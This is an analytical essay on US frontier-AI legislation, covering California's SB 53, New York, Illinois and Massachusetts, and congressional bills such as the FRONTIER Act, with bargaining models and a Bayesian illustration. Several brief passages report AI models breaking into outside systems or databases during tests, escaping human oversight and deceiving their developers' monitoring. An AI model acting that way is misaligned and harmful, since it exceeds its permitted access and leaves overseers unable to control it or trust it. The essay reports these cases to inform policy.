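The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet set out their remaining objections in a joint letter, which the September analysis reprints at length. They called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty. They thought 15 days might be too short to investigate an incident, and that special whistleblower rules for one industry would cause confusion. They also worried that criminals or foreign governments could steal the quarterly summaries from the Office of Emergency Services. This complaint shows how hard the groups were to satisfy, since legislators had made the summaries confidential in response to criticism.

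The associations also argued in their letter that the law should cover risky models regardless of the developer's size. They could cite the governor's own expert working group, which had warned against thresholds based on developer size because small companies such as DeepSeek in China can build influential and potentially risky models. But the objection is weaker than it looks, because frontier developers with less revenue still have to report incidents, publish basic information and protect whistleblowers. Dropping the revenue test would extend the full duties only to companies that had already trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a small developer with an efficient training method would still be exempt. The committee had also added the revenue test in July to spare start-ups the burdens that the industry had complained about in 2024.

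The most common criticism from the other side is that SB 53 requires little that companies were not already doing. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of the law "codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow". Anthropic made the same observation in support of the law, writing in its letter to the committee that without one, laboratories with ever more powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. On this view, the law is worth having even if it changes nothing at first, because it stops companies from abandoning these practices later under competitive pressure.

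Some supporters of SB 53 were also unhappy with what it lacked. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* quotes Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, complaining in 2026, with the law in force, that "AI companies grade their own homework". Audits would have addressed part of this problem, but legislators had cut them from SB 53. Secure AI Project still sponsored the bill and then asked another state for stricter rules, which is what the scale of strictness predicts of a group that expects no rule if a weak bill fails.

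Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst and former White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised its successor, SB 53, for its "respect for technical reality" and "measure of legislative restraint", according to AINews' *Anthropic backs California's AI safety bill SB 53, breaking with tech opposition*.

### Disclosure as a source of evidence

A more ambitious defence of SB 53 is that it produces the evidence lawmakers need to write better rules. Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues make this argument in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law. They start from what they call an evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait for proof may leave the public exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law lets governments act now without choosing the final rule. Companies design their own precautions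 and publish the reasoning, government bodies check the claims, and legislators can later require the practices that work.

Some advocates of light regulation also support the argument. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The phrase "starting point" is ambiguous, since people who want strict rules can accept disclosure as a first step, while people who want few rules can accept it in the hope that no more will follow. This ambiguity probably helped the bill pass, because the two groups did not have to agree on what should happen next.

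Whether the defence succeeds depends on how much the state learns, and the rules on incident reports leave gaps. Apart from deception that materially increases catastrophic risk, an event counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in injury, death or large-scale harm that the law defines as catastrophic. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have recently found unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A company whose model broke into a database without hurting anyone might have nothing to report. Safety investigators in aviation and medicine learn a great deal from near misses. The July version of SB 53 would have covered more near misses involving AI, including the theft of a model that nobody had yet misused. According to the Carnegie study itself, California still has to ensure that companies report enough information about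 serious incidents.

The public will see little of this information in detail. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary from January 2027, but without naming the companies. Assessments of internally used models are exempt from the state's public records law. Companies may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what they removed and why. Officials will therefore know more than researchers and journalists, and the law depends on them to use that information.

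SB 53 leaves open many choices about how to implement it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues identify several, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They expect the first decisions to shape California's approach for years. If officials accept a few vague pages as a framework, the law will produce little evidence. The researchers also urge California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, and they say the state's work on the subject should not end with SB 53.

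The people behind the study have close ties to the policy they defend. Cuéllar, one of its authors, co-led the working group that proposed "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic. Another author now works for the Office of Emergency Services, and Ball, a member of the study's advisory group, has moved to OpenAI. They know the law unusually well, but they are not neutral judges of whether its basic approach is right.

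### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before Wiener added disclosure rules to SB 53. The RAISE Act was stricter. As the Carnegie Endowment noted that July, it would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, protected contractors who reported dangers, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But unlike SB 53, it did not require a report on each new model or include a procedure for updating its definitions.

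Governor Kathy Hochul had still not decided in mid-October whether to sign New York's RAISE Act, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). She signed it in December in return for the legislature's promise to amend it in the next session, as New York's governors can do. The agreed changes dropped the ban on risky releases, brought the duties close to California's, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and gained an oversight office, which California's law lacks, in the state's Department of Financial Services.

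A compromise in one state can set the terms for the next, and California's law had changed the bargaining in New York by then. The large laboratories already had to comply with SB 53, so a New York law would mean little extra work for them unless it differed from California's. Hochul could ask for the same terms as California without seeming to side with companies that wanted no law at all. The RAISE Act's sponsors had less leverage over her, since even a veto, their worst outcome, would have left the main developers under California's rules.

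CSIS sees signs of an emerging consensus in the states on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. The idea also has supporters in both parties. In Michigan, Republican representative Sarah Lightner introduced a bill on AI safety and transparency in 2025.

Illinois added an annual audit requirement with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. An independent auditor must check that a developer follows its own safety framework and makes the disclosures the law requires. California's legislators had planned a similar audit for 2030 but deleted it. OpenAI accepted the Illinois requirement, although in 2024 it had argued that frontier models were a matter for the federal government. Its chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told WIRED that the company's policy now centered on passing a series of similar state laws.

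| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's signature | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Public safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 15 days, faster if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly check that the developer follows its own framework and the law |
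| Dangers of the model | Developer assesses them | Developer assesses them | Developer assesses them |

An audit of this kind checks whether a company keeps its promises, not whether those promises are adequate. If a developer's framework says it will test a model once before release to see whether it can help with biological weapons, the auditor can confirm that the test took place. The auditor does not assess whether one test is enough or whether the model is dangerous despite passing it.

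### The Massachusetts proposal

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate voted to have outsiders evaluate that second question as well. It attached AI rules to a $575.4 million economic development package and passed it just after midnight on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). Senator Barry Finegold sponsored the AI provisions. Senator Rush's amendment added the requirement for outside evaluations, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026).

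Under the amendment, a large developer would publish a risk report and update it at least every 180 days. The report would have to give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the danger. The developer would also hire two kinds of outsider, or one firm for both tasks:

- an auditor, who would check once a year that the company complies with most of the law's other duties, much as in Illinois
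- an evaluator, who would assess each type of catastrophic risk from the models at least once every 120 days.

The evaluator would get access to the company's most capable models and to unredacted documents, and could ask questions that the company must reasonably answer. The evaluation would cover how far the models can automate AI research and whether the evaluator disagrees with anything in the company's risk report. A public version would appear within 30 days. Ryan (2026) explains in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state could not use the findings to stop a company from developing AI. The duty is therefore still a form of disclosure, but the company would no longer be the only one to judge its models and describe the result.

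This divided the developers. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", and Encode and Secure AI Project also supported it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, summarising The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, reports that OpenAI and Google opposed it. OpenAI asked Massachusetts to consider yearly audits like those in Illinois and warned against "fragmented oversight".

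Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, told Ryan that the Illinois audit resembles a yearly car inspection of the brake lights and wipers. He compared the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. The comparison fairly describes the difference in work, but it also implies that the Illinois audit would miss problems the Massachusetts evaluations could find. OpenAI also argued that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks that worry lawmakers. The amendment does not require companies to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so any delay would come from the staff time involved or from a company's own reluctance to release the model before the evaluator has finished.

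Under the timetable, companies might have to hire the first evaluators before anyone has decided who is qualified. Evaluations would begin on 1 January 2027 or 180 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, but the attorney general would have a year from the date the act takes effect to publish standards for evaluators. California's committee was much more cautious, giving auditors until 2030 to prepare for an easier job.

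Evaluators may also depend on the companies they judge. The amendment forbids payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose their funding, but unless the state arranges other funding, the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. An evaluator who wants to be hired again in four months has a reason to be lenient. The attorney general could counter this by publishing ratings of evaluators or by pooling their funding.

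Anthropic paid for a poll of 1,264 registered voters to help make the case for proposed AI rules in Massachusetts. MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026) found broad support for the rules. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reported that most respondents wanted the state to lead on AI safety instead of waiting for others. Anthropic's interest in the rules is a reason to treat the result with caution. One person GBH interviewed thought even this proposal did not go far enough, and wanted a government official to have the power to block unsafe behaviour after reading the experts' findings.

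The House had passed its own version of the package 148–2 on 8 July without any rules on frontier AI, and Governor Maura Healey had not asked for them in her original proposal. Both would have to agree to such rules. Healey was also trying to attract AI companies to the state. Six legislators, including Finegold, have been negotiating a joint text since 30 July, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The session ends on 5 January 2027, and unfinished bills lapse. On 3 December one of the House negotiators, Representative Michlewitz, said lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in similar negotiations. Opponents of the evaluations can therefore win if the negotiators drop the AI rules to save the rest of the package or run out of time.

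## Trading state powers for federal rules in Congress

A company that trains frontier models faces separate laws in California, New York and Illinois. Only Congress can replace them with a single national law, so AI companies want it to preempt state laws. Many safety advocates want federal law to impose duties on AI companies, because a federal agency can have far more staff and expertise than a state office. In 2026 members of Congress tried to combine preemption and federal duties in one bill, so that states would lose some of their power over AI and companies would accept federal rules in return.

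Industry can welcome the national standard in this package but object to the audits, which safety advocates can welcome while objecting to the preemption of state laws.

On the scale of strictness, preemption works like a payment from the advocates to industry. Suppose again that industry's ideal is 2 and the advocates' is 10. Having one set of rules is worth *u* steps to industry, and losing state powers costs the advocates *s* steps. If industry expects a strictness of *f*<sub>I</sub> when the bill fails, it accepts a bill at *b* when (*b* − 2) − *u* is smaller than *f*<sub>I</sub> − 2, or in other words when *b* < *f*<sub>I</sub> + *u*. The advocates, who expect *f*<sub>A</sub>, accept it when *b* > *f*<sub>A</sub> + *s*. The two sides can agree only if

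*f*<sub>A</sub> + *s* < *f*<sub>I</sub> + *u*.

Suppose companies and safety advocates both expect rules with a strictness of 5 if the bill fails. Companies would accept up to 2 more points of strictness in exchange for a single set of rules, and advocates would need at least 1 more point to make up for the lost state powers. Any bill between 6 and 7 then suits both sides. If advocates come to value state powers at 3 points, they need a bill of at least 8, which is more than companies would accept. A drafter who wants a deal should therefore override the state laws that bother companies most and leave alone the ones that advocates would miss most.

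### Preemption with nothing in return

In 2025 a budget bill in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which its supporters later cut to five years. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that limit or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It offered advocates no federal rules in exchange, and Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that it would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

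President Trump then tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. A president cannot repeal a state law, so his December 2025 executive order relied partly on an existing federal ban on deceptive business practices. The order, as quoted by the technology trade association NetChoice, directed the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the ban, to explain when it overrides state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs". This reasoning would not obviously apply to a law like California's SB 53, which makes companies publish safety plans but does not tell them what their models should answer. Companies that wanted to be free of such laws still needed Congress to override them.

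### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined by two more members from each party, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Legislators publish discussion drafts for comment before they introduce a bill.

Both sponsors gave something up. Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, agreed to audits and penalties. Trahan, who had favoured more oversight of AI, agreed to limit the states' powers. She wrote that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April, moved her to act. Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, called the result a compromise "in the truest sense of the phrase, which means that everyone hates it".

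The draft took many of its disclosure rules from SB 53, some almost word for word. Every six months, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator licensed by the government. The evaluator would check whether the company complied with the law and took adequate precautions against catastrophic risk. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, to run the system.

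Bullock argues that advocates would have gained more than a little from the draft, even though three states already had similar rules, mainly because the federal government could write detailed regulations. He notes that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in cursory terms. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for such documents. It could also set rules for evaluators, whereas auditors in Illinois may compete to be the least demanding because the companies they check also pay them.

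These benefits depend on whether officials want to use the powers. Bullock acknowledges that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical about AI safety concerns. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported when the draft came out that the White House was also wary of strict requirements on companies.

### How much state law the draft would displace

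In return for the federal rules, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. They could still regulate how people use AI systems and how companies offer them to the public.

It was unclear how many state laws the draft would preempt. Trahan's office named a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The office also said that the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", a term the draft did not define. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft would not override the Illinois law.

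Bullock expects courts to read the clause broadly. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. Federal law stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California argued that it was regulating only sales, but the Court found that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouse operations. By the same reasoning, a state could not escape preemption by presenting a rule about training a model as a rule about selling it.

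The draft's definition of development includes training, fine-tuning and testing before release. Bullock therefore thinks the draft would almost certainly displace parts of a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, as well as Colorado's revised AI law. It might also displace state laws on child safety in chatbots, if companies can comply only by changing how they train their models. He is more concerned about the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when models will be more capable and their risks harder to deny.

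### Who objected to which half

The trade associations liked the preemption. TechNet, which represents technology executives, said the framework could help avoid "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation". NetChoice called the draft "a great start" and praised the national standard, but wanted changes to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing rules that it thought could expose trade secrets. News reports that listed NetChoice among the critics described its complaint accurately but could mislead readers about its position, which was closer to "support if amended" than to opposition.

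Groups focused on catastrophic risk had the opposite complaint. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supported independent evaluators and the focus on loss of control, but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and warned that it would turn a floor under AI regulation into a ceiling.

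Consumer groups doubted they would get anything for the loss of state laws. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said that without federal staff to enforce them, the new rules were "just words on paper". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". She also objected that companies could shape enforcement through the courts. State attorneys general could sue under the draft, but the federal government could freeze a state's case by filing its own.

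Haworth's "nothing" is wrong about the draft as a whole, which contained more oversight of frontier models than any state had, but it is closer to the truth for the groups she was describing. The draft had no child-safety rules, so children's groups stood to lose state laws in exchange for audits meant to prevent mass casualties. The advocates who would benefit most from the federal duties were often not the ones who would lose the most from preemption, which made it harder to win support for the package than the model with a single group of advocates predicts.

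The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry. It would require employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor, but the union leaders evidently did not think this made up for the loss of state laws. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, also objected, calling preemption a "non-starter".

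Bullock judged that the draft contained the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed but would do more harm than good if passed unchanged. He thought most of the AI safety community would support it or become neutral if it displaced only the three frontier-model laws it was replacing, which he called one-to-one preemption. He also wanted two problems in the federal half fixed. The whistleblower clause protected employees who reported a breach of federal law but not those who reported a serious danger that was legal, and the draft did not clearly specify what would happen to a company that hired an evaluator and then ignored the evaluator's advice.

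### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte introduced a shorter bill with Trahan, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It dropped the draft's sections on matters such as education and layoffs, narrowed the preemption and added a power to stop dangerous models. The text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations into three tiers:

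- Any such developer must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, must also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed evaluator, who judges at least every six months whether its precautions are adequate.

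The spending test covers companies that invest heavily before they sell much. It also helps start-ups, since a small company that crosses the compute threshold has only the lightest duties.

| | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum revenue for any duties | $50 million | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours |
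| Licensed evaluators | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Very large developers |
| Power to suspend a model | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| Whistleblower protection | For reports of federal violations | None |
| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating model development | Those on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date |

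Even if nobody is hurt, developers must report theft of a model, loss of control over it, or deception by the model that undermines their monitoring and materially increases catastrophic risk. This requirement would fill much of the gap that SB 53 leaves for near misses.

Under the evaluator's standard, precautions are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both. The bill sets no maximum level of risk, so a model with very large expected benefits could pass despite a real chance of killing many people. If an evaluator recommends a change, the company must explain within 14 days what it will do, and the evaluator then says whether that is enough. The bill has no specific penalty for a company that rejects the advice, although it requires the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Bullock's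 objection about ignored evaluators therefore still partly applied in July.

The penalty for ignoring an emergency order is much clearer. A company that violates one can be fined $10 million a day, and people who do so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years. The Secretary of Commerce can issue an order to restrict or suspend a model's development, release or use inside the company if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

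Companies got some protection in return for this power. The bill makes such orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Six weeks earlier, on 12 June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock explains that, in practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public without due process. A company that fears more actions like this may prefer a law with deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal. However, an official could still restrict a model on other grounds.

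The preemption is much closer to Bullock's one-to-one version. States could not impose new duties on developers in the three listed subjects, but they could still protect children, regulate the use of AI and enforce general laws. The list does not include whistleblower laws, so California's would probably survive. It also does not include a duty of reasonable care or liability for catastrophes, so on its face the bill would stop a state from requiring an incident report but might let it pass the stricter kind of rule that Wiener dropped after SB 1047. A state could not require developers to get a licence, because the list covers approvals as part of outside auditing.

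The July bill was worse for advocates in two other ways. Its preemption would be permanent unless Congress changed the law, with no clause to restore state powers if a court struck down the federal duties. The Commerce Department could also raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so the law's coverage could shrink over time but not expand to include smaller models that become dangerous. Anthropic had asked California for the same one-way rule in 2024.

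### The Senate talks and the September demands

Senate Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises a Reuters report, the bill would override state AI laws, let the government block unsafe models, and require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The senators had not published a text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted government experts to take part.

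OpenAI was the most supportive of these talks (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*), which fits its argument since 2024 that Washington should handle frontier models. But Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, publicly raised concerns, and Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected a difficult path because senators could not agree on how far to go. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

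On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals sent Senate leaders a letter with their minimum demands, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published. They asked for three things:

- The government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should have to examine models before companies release them or use them internally.
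- Federal law should be a floor, so that states can add stricter rules.

Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and other catastrophic-risk groups signed, as did Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. In June, groups like these had complained about different parts of the draft. Now they had a common list, so a legislator could no longer offer the catastrophic-risk groups audits and expect them to accept the loss of child-safety laws.

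The July version of the FRONTIER Act only partly met the demands. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but each company would choose its own risk thresholds. Evaluators would assess the largest developers, but companies could release a model without waiting for the assessment. The bill and the letter were incompatible on state powers. Even one-to-one preemption, which Bullock had considered a reasonable concession in July, would stop states from adding stricter rules on the three subjects.

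In the letter, the groups attributed the higher demands to the summer's incidents, citing whistleblowers and AI models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. The groups argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

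The Senate did not meet these demands either. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the negotiators could introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). At about the same time, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass a bill for an AI Safety Board without a full debate. A single objection can block such an attempt, and a Republican objected. Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate did pass two of his less controversial bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency.

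### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, the thresholds used in SB 53. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

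The casualty and damage thresholds in Anthropic's draft resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure is very different. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce orders the model switched off, and the company can challenge the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case before the model had to be switched off, so the model would stay in use during the case. Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a judge to decide first after what happened to Fable 5, but catastrophic-risk groups also had clear reason to worry about the delay.

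Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. A laboratory could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock said evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of the AI newsletter Transformer, considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act because evaluators could certify themselves and dangerous models would be much harder to block. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

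The draft would have displaced state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, but left child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. The FRONTIER Act covers the same three subjects, so advocates were being asked to trade state powers for similar but weaker federal ones. The proposal was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other political work. In July the company had praised the Massachusetts plan for outside evaluations, which a ban on state evaluation laws would presumably override. It had also funded Public First Action, which wants states to keep their authority.

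Anthropic replied within days that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and told lawmakers it would rewrite it. That answered one objection, but more precise preemption would not address unlicensed evaluators or the need to go to court first.

### The December bills

By 4 December, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act released by three House members. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, called the absence of preemption "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

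| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
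| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Republican sponsors | None | None | One |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the September demands. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. Hashim and colleagues see delay as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

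Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act to preserve states' power to go beyond its requirements, but Obernolte, who introduced the July version, had not formally signed on to the new one. Trahan said they were still talking. Obernolte had spent months seeking a Democrat who would accept preemption, and the revision removed this part of the deal, which he had wanted most, though he may have had other reasons for staying off the bill.

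### What each side now expects without a deal

By December, advocates had less reason to accept preemption than in June. The summer's incidents made it easier to argue for strict state laws, and the Democrats won control of the next Congress in November. Groups that disliked a bill in 2026 could reasonably hope for a better one in 2027. Trahan argued that Democrats should pass AI safeguards without waiting for the 2028 presidential election.

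What companies would face without a federal law had also become stricter and less predictable. In 2025 they could expect Washington to do nothing if a bill failed. By the end of 2026 the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw a model, and its new task force on superintelligence, the SI Force, had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as a formal version of what the administration already does. A company that faces federal restrictions anyway may prefer them in a law it can help write.

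Campaign spending can shift these expectations on both sides. If Leading the Future's spending convinces advocates that the next legislatures will be friendlier to industry, they should settle for less. Public First Action's spending could convince companies of the opposite. Groups can also pressure particular negotiators. In the week the June draft came out, Americans for Responsible Innovation began running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, and her later version left stronger state laws in place. The ads may have contributed, but so may the incidents, the coalition letter and the election. Hashim and colleagues expect AI campaign spending to be far larger in 2028 than in the midterms, so neither side can assume that the present balance will last.

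Without preemption, *u* and *s* are both zero, and the two sides can agree only if industry fears a stricter outcome than advocates expect. This could happen, because companies and advocates may judge the administration's intentions differently, but the election makes it less likely by raising advocates' hopes. A bill's supporters would then have to pass it over industry's objections or offer industry something other than preemption, such as protection from improvised federal orders.

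A Democratic majority could pass a bill in the House without industry's consent, but Trump could veto it, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Any of the three proposals not enacted before the present Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

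## What criticism from both sides shows about a law

Washington State's facial recognition law, the EU's AI Act and the Great American AI Act all drew complaints from people who wanted stricter rules and from people who wanted looser ones. Sponsors can defend such a law by arguing that if some critics think it is too strict and others think it is too weak, it must be about right. Journalists have long defended their work in the same way. The Nation's *Our Editor-in-Chief President*, a piece about President Obama's tax compromise, cites the adage that if both sides are complaining, "you must be doing something right". Its author thought that the best political course is not always the middle one.

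Criticism from both sides is some evidence that no single interest wrote the law. A company that controlled a legislature would have little reason to attack the laws it passed. The proposed moratorium on state AI laws was lopsided enough that it should have pleased one side, since it would have freed companies from state rules and given safety advocates nothing in return.

A law that two opposing sides criticize can still please a third party. Microsoft supported Washington's SB 6280, while the ACLU and the sheriffs' association both opposed it, "for essentially opposite reasons", as Biometric Update put it. The sheriffs' opposition is weak evidence about whether Microsoft had too much influence over the law.

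### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a new law is calibrated (about as strict as the harm and the costs justify), incoherent (its parts work against each other or against the law's purpose) or lopsided. Real laws can be both incoherent and lopsided, but treating the three as exclusive keeps the arithmetic simple. Before hearing any reactions, an observer gives each a probability of one third.

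The observer then estimates how often each kind of law draws criticism from both sides. A calibrated law disappoints everyone who wanted something else, so the chance is 0.9. An incoherent law also disappoints nearly everyone, so the chance is again 0.9. For a lopsided law it is 0.6, because the side that won often complains anyway. The overall chance of two-sided criticism is

(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.8.

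By Bayes' rule, the probability that the law is calibrated, given that both sides criticise it, is (0.9 × 1/3) ÷ 0.8 = 0.375. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

| Kind of law | Probability at the start | Chance that both sides criticise it | Probability if both sides do | Probability if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.333 | 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| Incoherent | 0.333 | 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.167 |
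| Lopsided | 0.333 | 0.6 | 0.250 | 0.667 |

Criticism from both sides counts a little against the law being lopsided, but it can't distinguish a calibrated law from an incoherent one. Changing the assumed rate at which lopsided laws draw such criticism does not help. If that rate were only a tenth, the probability that the law is lopsided would fall to about 0.05, but the probabilities that it is calibrated and that it is incoherent would still be equal, at about 0.47 each. Sponsors who want to show that their law is well designed need other evidence.

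In this example, an observer learns more when one side does not complain, because the probability that the law is lopsided then rises from one third to two thirds. But the absence of complaint can still mislead. The catastrophic-risk groups that sponsored California's SB 1047 campaigned for the weakened bill, but they expected no law at all if it failed, so their support did not mean they had got everything they wanted.

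### Why complaint is cheap

A press statement takes little effort, and a group can gain from criticising a law it is willing to accept, so a figure as high as 0.6 for lopsided laws is plausible.

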